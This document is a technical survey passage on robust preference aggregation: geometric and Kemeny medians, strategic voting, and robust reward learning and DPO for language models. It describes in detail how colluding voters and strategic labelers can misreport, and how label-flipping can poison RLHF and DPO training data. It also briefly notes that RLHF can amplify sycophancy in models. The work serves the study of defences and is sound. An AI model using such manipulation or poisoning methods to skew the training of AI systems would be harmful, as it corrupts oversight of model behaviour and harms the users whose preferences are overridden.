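As with the regularized median, we can picture each voter pulling a marker with a force of 1, now in several dimensions. Without the spring, the marker comes to rest at the geometric median, where the pulls cancel. The force is constant because moving the marker one unit straight towards a voter's report always shortens the distance to it by one unit. El-Mhamdi and colleagues regard this constant force per voter as a principle of fairness.

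This constant force prevents a minority from dragging the result arbitrarily far. Suppose *T* honest voters face a smaller number *S* of colluders. Let Δ be the distance from the honest voters' own geometric median to the most remote honest report. If the marker sits at a distance *r* greater than Δ from that median, all the honest reports lie in a cone around the direction back to it. Each honest voter therefore pulls the marker back with a force of at least √(1 − Δ²/*r*²), and the colluders can resist with a combined force of at most *S*. The marker can come to rest only where the colluders can match the honest pull, which gives

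$$r \le \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{1 - (S/T)^2}}$$

With 100 honest voters, 50 colluders can move the result at most 1.15Δ from the honest median, 90 at most 2.29Δ, and 99 at most 7.09Δ. With 100 colluders, there is no limit. The geometric median therefore has the same breakdown point as the ordinary median, about one half. The guarantee is weak if honest people disagree widely, because a single remote honest report makes Δ large. It also doesn't automatically extend to large models. Hoang (2024) proved in *The poison of dimensionality* that with enough parameters, attackers can make almost any linear or logistic regression model a stationary point of training, even when the geometric median limits their influence at every step.

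### How a voter can still gain

A voter can't pull harder than anyone else, but they can change the direction of their pull by misreporting. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example with three voters, to which we add numbers. One voter wants (0, 0), another wants a point extremely far out along the first axis, and a third wants (0, 10). If all three are honest, the result is about (2.9, 5.0), which is 5.8 from the third voter's ideal. If the third voter reports (0, 15) instead, the result is about (4.3, 7.5), which is 5.0 from their ideal. The third voter accepts a worse result on the first feature for a larger improvement on the second. Honesty leaves them about 1.15 times as far from their ideal as misreporting does, a ratio El-Mhamdi and colleagues call the strategic gain.

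They then prove that the gain has no constant upper bound. Four equally large camps report (−*X*, −1), (−*X*, 1), (*X*, −1) and (*X*, 1), so opinion is polarized on the first feature when *X* is large. Near the centre, the marker resists movement along the second feature *X*² times as strongly as movement along the first. One more voter can therefore move the result anywhere within a long, flat ellipse. An honest report achieves the voter's ideal exactly if it lies inside the ellipse. When the ideal lies outside, an honest report may not produce the closest reachable result, and for some ideals the gain grows without limit as *X* grows.

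In the theorem's proof, the voter's ideal is extremely close to the result of reporting honestly. With 10,000 other voters, the distance is about one millionth of a unit, so the voter gains very little by misreporting, even though it removes most of that distance. El-Mhamdi and colleagues say that such strong incentives are unlikely in practice, because the ideal must lie in a very precise spot.

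For large populations, El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove a limit on how much a voter can gain by misreporting. It applies if the other voters' reports come independently from one smooth distribution over at least five dimensions. Let Λ be the strongest resistance in any direction divided by the weakest. As the number of voters grows, the largest possible gain stays at or below the limit with high probability, and the limit lies between (1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) and Λ. If resistance is equal in all directions, Λ and the limit are both 1, which means nobody gains by misreporting. If Λ is 4, the limit is between 1.25 and 4, and if Λ is 100, it is between 5.05 and 100. In a two-dimensional simulation, they drew 500,000 reports from a normal distribution and added 5,000 strategic voters who shared a target. Gains were larger when the distribution was more stretched, which fits this pattern. They searched for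 the best misreport with a heuristic, so the true gains may be higher.

The limit assumes that other people's reports are fixed, so it doesn't cover what happens when everyone responds to everyone else. A strategic voter does best by reporting a vector closer to the polarized direction than their real one. If many voters do this, the reports become flatter, and the incentive to do it grows. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn of a "vicious cycle" that ends with voters ignoring every feature except the most polarized one. Their proof suggests this could happen but doesn't establish that it would. They do prove that the incentive is stronger for voters who care most about the polarized features, as people often do in politics.

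They propose the skewed geometric median as a remedy. The designer rescales the features, finds the geometric median in the rescaled space, and converts it back to the original units. Shrinking a polarized feature weakens everyone's pull along it and gives them relatively more power over the other features. With the right rescaling, the rule becomes strategyproof in the limit of a large population, at least for voters with one particular set of priorities. But El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open whether a suitable rescaling always exists and how to find it. In the example with four camps, rescaling the two features doesn't help, because resistance along the second feature remains *X*² times as strong whatever the scale. Voters with different priorities may also need different rescalings, but the designer can choose only one.

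### The median of a set of rankings

To find a middle ranking, we need a distance between rankings. The Kendall tau distance is the number of pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite order, so A, B, C is at distance 1 from B, A, C and distance 3 from C, B, A. The Kemeny median is the ranking with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to everyone's ranking. Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, note that the Borda count instead minimises the total of the squared differences in position. The Borda count is therefore the counterpart of the mean.

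Suppose three people rank A, B, C and two rank B, A, C. The Borda count gives A 8 points and B 7. If the two people who prefer B move A to the bottom, A drops to 6 points and B wins. The Kemeny median is A, B, C in both cases, because three of the five people still prefer A to B.

The Kemeny median is much harder to compute than the Borda count, which only requires adding points and sorting. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible rankings, and no known method is fast for every long list.

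The Kemeny median also has a statistical justification. In the Mallows model, which the statistician Colin Mallows introduced in 1957, everyone's ranking is a noisy copy of one central ranking, and the probability of a ranking π is

$$P(\pi) = \frac{\phi^{\,d(\pi,\pi^*)}}{Z}$$

Here π* is the central ranking, *d* is the Kendall tau distance, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter φ lies between 0 and 1 and measures the noise. At 0 everyone reports the central ranking, and at 1 every ranking is equally likely. With three items and φ = 0.5, 38% of people report the central ranking and 5% report its reverse. The probability of a whole preference profile depends on φ raised to the total distance, so the profile is most probable when the central ranking is the Kemeny median, the ranking with the smallest total distance.

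The median does well in tests that start from a shared ranking and add outliers. *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces* (2025) started with 21 noisy copies of a ranking of seven items and replaced some of them with copies of a very different ranking. With up to eight replacements, the median usually still matched the original exactly, while the error of the mean ranking grew steadily. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) tested several methods on Mallows data with random and adversarial contamination. The Kemeny median was the most robust, followed by the Copeland rule, which orders items by how many majority contests they win. The paper also took Borda and Copeland rankings and swapped neighbouring items wherever a majority preferred the opposite order. This repair takes little computation and consistently recovered the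 Kemeny median.

### Close majorities and ties

These tests favour the median because most people in them agree about most pairs. When opinion is closely divided, a very small change can reverse much of the result.

The usual breakdown point doesn't suit rankings, because nobody can push a ranking further than a complete reversal. Goibert and colleagues instead calculate a breakdown function, which gives the smallest share of reports that must change to flip a chosen fraction of the pairs. They prove upper and lower bounds on it for the Kemeny median. For the upper bound, they imagine an attacker who replaces some copies of the consensus ranking with its reverse, which shifts the count on every pair.

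In one of their examples, with four items, changing less than 5% of the distribution flips at least half of the pairs. How much an attacker has to change depends heavily on the population. If nearly everyone reports the same ranking, the attacker has to change a large share of the reports to affect the median. If every ranking is about equally common, a small change can completely reverse the median. If people are divided only over two neighbouring items, changing a few reports can swap those two but do little else. This last case matters commercially because a few fake reviews can put a product above its closest rivals. The four-item example also shows that no choice of distance makes a median ranking more robust than the alternatives against every size of attack.

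Goibert and colleagues propose allowing ties where the evidence is fragile. Suppose the Kemeny median is A, B, C, D, but only 52% of people prefer B to C and 51% prefer C to D, while 70% prefer B to D. We could reasonably tie B with C, or C with D, but the other narrow majority would still determine an order. Tying all three would hide the clear majority for B over D.

Their method, Downward Merge, starts from a Kemeny median and a threshold for how large a majority can be before a tie is unacceptable. It finds the pair with the largest majority within the threshold, ties those two items and everything between them, and repeats until no further merge is allowed. A simpler version that starts with the closest pair can only tie C with D, or B, C and D together. Downward Merge can also tie B with C, or A, B and C together, if the designer sets a suitable threshold.

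Goibert and colleagues compared Downward Merge with the Kemeny median on several distributions over four items. They measured robustness to an attack that flips at least one pair, and accuracy by the average distance between the result and people's rankings. Downward Merge was much more robust and lost almost no accuracy when opinion was concentrated on two neighbouring rankings, and also on randomly generated distributions. It made no difference when nearly everybody agreed or when all rankings were about equally likely. A threshold of 50 percentage points ties every item, so no attack can change the result, but the result contains no information.

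Part of the measured improvement comes from counting an attack as harmless if it turns a tie into a strict order, even when the attacker wanted that order. A recommendation system that can show only one item at the top still has to break the tie, and an attacker might be able to influence that step instead.

### Colluding voters and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

The Kemeny median resisted the two people who moved A to the bottom, but no reasonable voting rule can resist every such attempt. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently in the 1970s. Suppose a rule picks one winner from three or more candidates, every candidate can win under some set of votes, and voters may hold any ranking. Such a rule can be strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship.

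Voters can sometimes make their favourite win a Kemeny election by misreporting their preferences. Suppose that, of nine voters, three rank A, B, C, four rank B, A, C, and two rank C, A, B. The Kemeny median is A, B, C. If the four who rank B first move A to the bottom of their ballots, majorities prefer A to B by 5 to 4, B to C by 7 to 2, and C to A by 6 to 3. No ranking can agree with all three majorities, so the Kemeny rule overrides the narrowest one and returns B, C, A. If only three of the four misreport, A, B, C ties with B, C, A, so one person's ballot can decide the result.

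The theorem doesn't apply to the medians for scores and vectors because they rely on single-peaked preferences. Rankings of unrelated options have no such structure, so a designer who wants protection against manipulation has to accept a weaker guarantee than strategyproofness.

Liu and Moitra (2021), in *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*, limit how far colluders can move the result instead of trying to remove every incentive to misreport. They assume that honest voters' rankings are independent draws from a single Mallows model. Up to 10% of all voters may collude, and the colluders may see every honest ballot before choosing their own. The algorithm estimates each item's average position while filtering out suspicious patterns in the ballots. Recognising those patterns requires an estimate of how honest rankings vary, which depends on the unknown central ranking. The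 algorithm therefore alternates between improving its estimate of the variation and its estimate of the central ranking.

They measure error by squaring the number of places by which each item is out of position, adding up the squares and taking the square root. If a share ε of the voters collude, the error is at most a constant multiple of

$$\frac{\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon)}{1-\phi}$$

given enough voters. The limit doesn't grow with the number of items. The quantity 1/(1 − φ) is roughly the number of places by which a typical honest voter displaces an item. If that is 100 places and 1% of voters collude, the formula gives about 4.6, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified.

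Ignoring logarithmic factors, the theorem requires (*n*/ε)² ballots for *n* items, which comes to 4 million for 100 items and 5% colluders. When there is less noise, so that 1 − φ is larger than the share of colluders, a majority vote on each pair is enough to recover the central ranking. The new algorithm is useful when honest voters are so noisy that their votes on most pairs are nearly tied.

Earlier work by Mossel and colleagues covered coalitions no larger than about the square root of the number of voters. In an election with a million voters, that is about 1,000 colluders, compared with 100,000 for Liu and Moitra. However, Mossel and colleagues assumed less about honest voters, and they studied only whether a coalition could change the winner, with a fixed number of candidates.

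Neither result contradicts Gibbard and Satterthwaite, since a colluder may still gain a little by misreporting. Liu and Moitra's guarantee also assumes that honest people differ from the central ranking only through random noise. If 8% of voters sincerely hold the opposite ranking, they count as colluders under the guarantee, which ensures that the result stays close to what the other 92% want.

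## Proofs about reward models learned from human comparisons

The rules so far start from scores, vectors or rankings that people report in full. Developers who train language models usually have only comparisons, so they must estimate people's preferences before they can limit anyone's influence. They also may not know who made which comparison.

### Without identities, only comparisons can be trimmed

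Suppose labelers compare three answers, A, B and C, and every pair splits 50–50. Half the labelers might rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so nobody puts B first. Or half might rank them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A, so half put B first. The pooled comparisons are the same in both cases. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) points out that infinitely many populations can produce the same pooled data, so nobody can recover individual preferences from it. A developer with only pooled data can drop comparisons that look wrong, but can't drop a person or check whether the dropped comparisons all came from the same people.

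Pooling comparisons limits how much a person with extreme preferences can affect the result. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) considers an option that 70% of users like a little and 30% strongly dislike. Compared with the alternative, it is worth 1 to the first group and −*M* to the second. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first group chooses it 73% of the time. If *M* is 100, the second group practically never does. The option therefore wins about 51% of all comparisons and gets the higher score, although its average utility is −29.3. Raising *M* to 1,000 leaves the win rate at about 51%, because the second group already practically never chooses the option.

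Aouad and colleagues also show that if the features of the answers follow a normal distribution, the pooled fit is proportional to a weighted average of the users' preference vectors. A user's weight is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that they choose the first answer in a pair. The value of *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when a user is equally likely to choose either answer and 0.0099 when they are 99% likely to choose one of them.

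Their formula implies that the pooled fit limits the influence of the users who care most, which is milder than their conclusion that it ignores those users. A user's weight shrinks about as fast as their preference vector grows, so the product of the two levels off. With a single feature that follows a standard normal distribution, a user with a coefficient of 1 contributes 0.21 to the average, one with a coefficient of 10 contributes 0.39, and one with a coefficient of 1,000 contributes 0.40. Labelers with very strong preferences therefore have roughly equal influence if they answer equally many comparisons, much as every voter pulls on the geometric median with the same force. This protects the result against extreme labelers but prevents the developer from recovering the weighted sum that Harsanyi's theorem recommends, so whether it is a defect depends on the goal.

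### The Sign Estimator

Aouad and colleagues want to estimate the average utility, so they propose fitting the scores with the Sign Estimator. The usual method penalises a score gap that predicts the wrong probability of a labeler preferring one answer to another. The Sign Estimator counts only how often the scores order two answers differently from the labeler, and picks the scores with the fewest such errors.

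The proof requires users' utilities to be distributed symmetrically around the average. More than half of the comparisons then favour A over B exactly when A has the higher average utility, so ranking options by the majority on each pair gives the same order as ranking them by average utility. For preference vectors, the method recovers the direction of the average vector but not its length. The error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

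The Sign Estimator relies on the population being symmetric, which makes the median and the mean equal. When they differ, it can't detect a minority's strong feelings. In the example with the 70% and the 30%, it also chooses the option with an average utility of −29.3, because that option wins 51% of the comparisons.

The Sign Estimator did well in a simulation that didn't impose the symmetry assumption. Aouad and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini how likely each of 200 personas, based on long interviews with real people, was to prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs. They fitted a preference vector to each persona and treated the average of these vectors as the truth. With 200,000 simulated comparisons, the usual method's vector was 63° from the average and the Sign Estimator's was 41°. The share of pairs that the fitted scores misordered fell from roughly 13% to under 8% (12% and 8%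 in the abstract). The Sign Estimator also did better than a method that used labelers' identities to sort them into two, three or five groups. These results show that the Sign Estimator can work despite some asymmetry, at least among simulated personas whose preferences differed only modestly.

### Rare losses and near-certain preferences

A single comparison can't contain an extreme number, but it can still have a large effect on the fitted scores. Suppose A beats a poor answer C in 99% of comparisons, B beats C in 98%, and nobody has compared A with B. The Bradley-Terry model estimates A's odds of beating B by dividing A's odds of beating C (99 to 1) by B's odds of beating C (49 to 1). The result is about 2 to 1, or a 67% chance that A beats B.

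Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, use these figures to show the effect a small training error can have. They raise and lower A's rate against C by about one percentage point, as differences in training settings might.

| A's losses to C in 10,000 comparisons | Score gap between A and C | Predicted rate at which A beats B |
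|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 99.5% |
| 100 | 4.6 | 67% |
| 199 | 3.9 | 50% |

The paper prints 0.96 for the first case, but its own formula gives 0.995. At the starting point, a small change in A's rate against C changes the prediction for A against B by about 22 times as much. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this sensitivity has no upper limit as preferences approach certainty, and that it affects every model of this general kind.

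Trimming is risky because the odds that a good answer beats a poor one depend on the number of losses, which is very small. If A has lost to C once in 1,000 comparisons, the best-fitting gap between their scores is 6.9. If a filter drops that loss as an obvious mistake, no finite gap fits best, because a larger gap always fits a perfect record better. Developers can add a penalty for large scores, but then the size of the gap depends on the penalty they choose.

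Rare losses can also reverse the ranking of whole groups of answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that answers that agree with the user can win almost all their comparisons and still receive a lower average reward than answers that don't, so a high win rate alone doesn't determine which group the reward model favours. For example, suppose nine in ten agreeing answers score 5, the tenth scores −60, and every answer that doesn't agree scores 0. The agreeing answers win 89% of the time, but their average score is −1.5.

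### When a share of the comparisons is wrong

Some researchers assume that an unknown share of the comparisons is corrupt and try to limit the damage. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues describe two early versions of this approach, both from 2024, in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Mandal and colleagues let an attacker change both the labels and the material that the labelers compared, while Bukharin and colleagues considered only an attacker who flips labels.

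In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. They assume that a share ε of the labels, below one half, has been flipped. They want the influence of a flipped label to fall to zero as the label becomes more absurd, which is a stronger requirement than limiting the damage it can do. Statisticians call this property redescending.

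Ordinary DPO lacks this property, and the paper proves that four variants lack it too, including two that other researchers designed to be robust. Let *p* be the probability that the trained model assigns to a label. Under DPO, a flipped label's effect on training is proportional to 1 − *p*, so the labels to which the model assigns the lowest probability have the largest effect. Like a clipped mean, DPO limits their effect but doesn't remove it. The new method, Hölder-DPO, multiplies the effect by *p* to the power γ, with a default γ of 2.

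| Probability the model assigns to the label | Pull under DPO | Pull under Hölder-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.081 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

Hölder-DPO also estimates the share of flipped labels. It then ranks all comparisons by plausibility and marks the least plausible ones, up to that share, as mislabeled. This doesn't require a set of labels known to be correct, but the theory assumes that a correct model would assign flipped labels extremely low probability.

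Fujisawa and colleagues tested Hölder-DPO on film reviews. They trained the language model GPT2-large on 10,000 comparisons between possible continuations of a review, took the correct labels from a sentiment classifier, and flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels. Hölder-DPO achieved a higher average reward than the other methods throughout this range. Its estimates of the flipped share were accurate up to 20% but too low beyond that. With 40% flipped, the default setting marked 24% of the comparisons, finding about 2,200 of the 4,000 flipped labels and wrongly marking about 170 correct ones. With γ at 6, it found about 3,430 but wrongly marked about 690, so a developer who removes more bad labels this way also loses more good ones.

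In tests on multilingual conversations, again with 40% of the labels flipped, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the preferred answers in the data set. Ministral-8B's answers won 63% of these comparisons when it was trained with Hölder-DPO, 61% with the best earlier variant of DPO, and 58% with ordinary DPO. For NeMo-12B, the figures were 65%, 62% and 60%.

The researchers then applied the method to the unaltered Anthropic HH data set, a widely used collection of judgments about helpful and harmless answers, and estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong. Removing those comparisons improved the results of every training method, as judged by GPT-4, and ordinary DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data.

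These experiments are good evidence that the method finds randomly flipped labels, but weaker evidence about real disagreement. If 95% of people prefer A and 5% sincerely prefer B, the comparisons of that 5% look just like flipped labels. Among the removed comparisons, the researchers found many in which both answers gave information that a model should have refused to give. Neither answer in such a pair is good, so inconsistent choices aren't necessarily mistakes. Because GPT-4 was the judge, the improvement shows that the remaining labels matched GPT-4's judgment better, which might not satisfy the people whose comparisons were removed.

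### How one labeler can ruin a policy

If the developer knows who made each comparison, they can fit a separate preference vector to each labeler and combine the vectors. Kleine Buening and colleagues study what happens when labelers anticipate this. In their model, each of *k* labelers has a preference vector over known features of the answers and compares *n* pairs. An honest labeler's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with their real vector, while a strategic labeler chooses as if they had a different one. Labelers care about the final policy, which is how the trained system chooses answers. The developer wants the policy with the highest average utility for the labelers.

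Fitting people separately removes the protection that pooling gave. A labeler who consistently chooses by one feature gets a large fitted weight on it, which has the same effect as writing an extreme number. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example that we can fill in with ten labelers and a maximum vector length of 9:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
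| Answer B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.995 |
| Real weights of nine labelers | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Real weights of the tenth labeler | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| What the tenth labeler reports | 0 | 0 | 9 |

If everyone is honest, A has a total utility of 8.91 and B has 0.1. The tenth labeler's false report raises B's apparent total to 8.96, so a method that adds up the fitted rewards picks B. The real average utility drops from 0.89 to 0.01. Nobody cares about the third feature, not even the tenth labeler. The false report uses it only because B has so much of it.

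The attack works because the honest labelers use only a ninth of the permitted length. If the maximum were 1, the tenth labeler could add no more than about 1 to B's total, too little to beat A's 8.91. But a low maximum also shortens the vectors of people who really care more, and rescaling everyone to the same length would again require a judgment about how to compare people's preferences.

The researchers also show that methods that maximise the utility of the worst-off labeler can be manipulated. By contrast, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds a case where ordinary pooled RLHF is safe from manipulation. If labelers always make the same choice when shown the same comparison, they can misreport only which answer they prefer, not how strongly they prefer it. In that limit, RLHF converges to a strategyproof rule that decides each issue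 by a separate vote.

### Why strategyproofness can cost nine tenths of the welfare

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best possible welfare. The proof turns an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes an answer with its own feature, and each labeler gets a utility of 1 from their favourite, slightly less than 1 from their second choice, and almost 0 from the rest. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, it must either follow one fixed labeler or always choose between the same two answers.

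Suppose the method follows Ana, who ranks A first and B second, while nine others rank B first and A last. The method picks A, with a total utility of about 1, although B would give almost 10. If the method can only choose between two fixed answers, both can be worth almost nothing to everybody.

Choosing at random doesn't help, because a strategyproof random method must be a lottery over rules that follow one labeler and rules that choose between two fixed answers. Suppose each of the ten labelers has a different favourite, but all have the same second choice. Picking that second choice would give a total of nearly 10. A method that follows a random labeler never picks it, and one that chooses between two fixed answers will usually miss it if there are enough possible answers. The expected total is again about 1.

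This is a worst-case result, so even following a single labeler may work well in a group with similar preferences. But more data can't improve the guarantee, because the proof applies even when the developer knows every reported vector exactly.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

To escape this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the set of problems. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, uses maximum likelihood estimates (MLEs), the vectors that make each labeler's choices as probable as possible. It has four steps:

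1. Fit a preference vector to each labeler's comparisons.
2. Surround each fitted vector with a region that very probably contains the vector the labeler reported. More comparisons make the region smaller.
3. Take one vector from each region and compute their coordinate-wise median. Repeat this for every possible combination to get the set of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by the plausible median that is least favourable to it, and choose the policy with the highest score.

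In the example with ten labelers, the median of the reported vectors is (1, 0, 0), so with enough comparisons the method picks A and the tenth labeler's false report has no effect.

The theory makes the strong assumption that the available policies' average features fill a box, so the developer can set each feature to any level within its range without affecting the others. The best policy then sets a feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. Only the sign of each weight matters, and a labeler can't improve a median's sign by misreporting their weight. The assumption fails whenever features conflict. For example, no policy can maximise both thoroughness and brevity. It also fails in the proof of the 1/*k* limit, where choosing one answer more often means choosing another less often, so the method doesn't contradict that result.

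With exact knowledge of the reported vectors, the method would be fully strategyproof. In practice, estimation errors can give a median weight near zero the wrong sign, and a labeler might gain by exaggerating to prevent this. The gain is at most

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where *d* is the number of features, δ is the permitted probability that the guarantee fails, and *C* is an unspecified constant. The factor κᵢ measures how poorly labeler *i*'s comparisons cover the policy they say least about. All policies matter here, because a false report might lead to any of them. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain.

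The second bound limits how far the average utility falls short of the best possible:

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} + C\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here κ* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term comes from using a median instead of a mean, and it shrinks as the number of labelers grows. The second comes from estimating everyone's vector, and it grows with the number of labelers. Going from 10 to 40 labelers halves the first term, if we ignore the logarithms. To keep the second term from growing, each labeler must make 16 times as many comparisons, which multiplies the total number of comparisons by 64.

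Because of the first term, the bound is safe only if the population is symmetric, or close to it, a condition missing from the published proof. The proof relies on the median approaching the mean in any population without heavy tails, which is false. If 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of 4, the mean is 1 and the median is −1, no matter how many labelers there are. The method would then minimise the feature even though its mean weight is positive.

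When there is a correct answer, a median has another drawback. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies a platform that repeatedly collects labelers' estimates of how likely one answer is to be preferred. Even if everyone is honest and one labeler is always exactly right, the median never gives that labeler more weight, so its average error doesn't shrink to zero over time.

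### Pruning reward functions that disagree with the population

Halpern and colleagues replace the single reward model with an ensemble, a weighted collection of reward functions. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, functions with 70% of the total weight should too. The calibration error ε is the average squared difference between these two shares. The researchers prove that 25 functions are enough for an error of 0.01, so an ensemble can be accurate without including every annotator's view. In their experiments on four data sets, ensembles of two to four functions matched the annotators' shares better than any single function could.

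A well-calibrated ensemble may contain a function with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues measure how extreme a function is by its disagreement score, the probability that it disagrees with a random annotator about a random pair. They call a function an outlier if its score exceeds

$$\beta\,\Phi_{\min} + (\beta+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

where Φ_min is the lowest score that any function can achieve and β is a number of at least 2 that the developer chooses. They prove that outliers hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight, and that the developer can remove them all while keeping the calibration error at or below (√ε + 1/(β − 1))². A larger β gives a better guarantee but tolerates more extreme functions.

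In Reddit TL;DR, a data set of comparisons between summaries, an average of 84% of annotators agree with the majority. A function that always sides with the majority would disagree with 16% of the annotators, so Φ_min is at least 0.16. If ε is 0.01 and β is 3, the threshold is at least 3 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.88. Even a function that sides with the minority on every pair scores only 0.84, so the rule excludes nobody. Yet the guarantee allows an error of up to 0.36, while predicting a 50–50 split for every pair gives an error of at most 0.25.

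Disagreement scores can't exceed 1, so the rule certainly excludes nobody once the threshold is above 1. That happens when β is greater than (1 − √ε)/(Φ_min + √ε). The table shows this limit for all four data sets, using the lowest possible Φ_min. (PersonalLLM's labels come from models that score the answers, not from people.)

| Data set | Average majority | Lowest possible Φ_min | Limit on β if ε = 0 | Limit on β if ε = 0.01 |
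|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 63% | 0.37 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | 74% | 0.26 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| PersonalLLM | 76% | 0.24 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 84% | 0.16 | 6.3 | 3.5 |

On MultiPref, an error of 0.01 makes the rule useless, because β must be at least 2. On the other three datasets, the threshold is below 1 for some values of β, but the guarantee is better than predicting 50–50 only when β is above 3.5, where the threshold exceeds 1. The rule works better with perfect calibration. On Reddit TL;DR with β = 5, the threshold is then 0.80, which would exclude the function that always sides with the minority, and the error after pruning is at most 0.0625.

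The definition is lenient when opinion is divided, which seems reasonable, since every function then disagrees with many people. The procedure in the proof is less lenient because it removes a fixed share of the functions, like a trimmed mean. It ranks them by their distance from the ensemble's predictions and removes the most distant ones, up to 1/(β − 1) of the total weight. With ten equally weighted functions and β = 5, it removes two, even if none is an outlier.

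## What robust rules do to minorities

The proofs about trimming, medians and capped influence depend on the number of bad reports, regardless of why people sent them. A sincere minority can send the same reports as a group of attackers, and any limit on the attackers' influence then applies to the minority too.

### One profile, two explanations

Suppose 80 people give an outcome a score of 5 and 20 people give it 100. The 20 might be paid attackers or sincere dissenters, and a rule that uses only the preference profile can't distinguish them. If 20 attackers can never move the result more than 2 points from what the other 80 would have got, neither can 20 sincere people. Likewise, a rule that gives every sincere fifth of the population a certain amount of influence must give the same amount to an attacker with a fifth of the accounts.

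The rules differ in how much influence they leave to the 20:

| Rule | Result | Change caused by the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 24 | 19 |
| Trimmed mean (10% dropped at each end) | 16.9 | 11.9 |
| LrMean with *L* = 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Clipped mean (limits 0 and 10) | 6 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean (20% dropped at each end) | 5 | 0 |
| Median | 5 | 0 |

The lighter trimmed mean doesn't bound this group's influence, because 20% is above its breakdown point. If the 20 had reported 10,000, the result would have been 1,254. LrMean and the clipped mean do bound the minority's influence, while still leaving it some. The median is completely unaffected by the 20 only because the other 80 agree with each other. If the 80 were spread evenly between 0 and 10, their median would be 5, and adding 20 people above them would raise it to about 6.25.

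So the argument shows that a rule can't restrain attackers more than it restrains dissenters who send the same reports. Dissenters may still have some influence, and a developer may still be able to tell the two groups apart using evidence that the reports don't contain. The developer can get that evidence by verifying accounts, questioning people again or listening to their reasons.

### A majority and a minority with different priorities

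In the Moral Machine study, millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should sacrifice in an unavoidable accident. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed in 2018 to fit a preference vector to each participant and average the vectors. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined what this does to a minority. In their model, everyone in the majority has one preference vector and everyone in the minority has another, both of length 1. The system then chooses between random pairs of outcomes whose features favour no direction. If the angle between two vectors is θ, in radians, the probability that they rank a random pair the same way is

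$$\frac{\pi - \theta}{\pi}$$

Two groups whose vectors are at right angles agree on half of all pairs, and groups whose vectors are 150 degrees apart agree on a sixth. The average of the two groups' vectors lies between them. If the groups' vectors are an angle θ apart and the average is an angle φ from the majority's, the minority wins a share φ/θ of the disputed pairs.

If 70% of people have the preference vector (1, 0) and 30% have (0, 1), the mean is (0.7, 0.3). The mean is 23 degrees from the majority's vector, and the two groups are 90 degrees apart, so the minority wins 23/90 of the disputes, or about 26%. Feffer and colleagues show that the minority's share of victories is always below its share of the population, and that it shrinks as the groups move further apart. They don't analyse trimmed means, but the same geometry applies. If the designer drops 10% of the reports at each end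 of each coordinate, the mean moves to (0.75, 0.25), which is closer to the majority's vector.

| Angle between the groups | Share of pairs in dispute | Minority wins under the mean | Under the trimmed mean | Under the coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% | 25% | 0% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% | 20% | 0% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% | 9% | 0% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% | 3% | 0% |

Trimming removes equal numbers of reports from the two ends, which here means a third of the minority's reports but only a seventh of the majority's. In general, a minority with a share α at one end has a share of (α − *t*)/(1 − 2*t*) after trimming a share *t* from each end. Trimming 10% from each end therefore reduces a 30% minority to 25%, and trimming 30% removes it entirely. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting whether a constraint suppresses some populations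 disproportionately. For trimming, researchers who know roughly how large the groups are could work this out before collecting any data.

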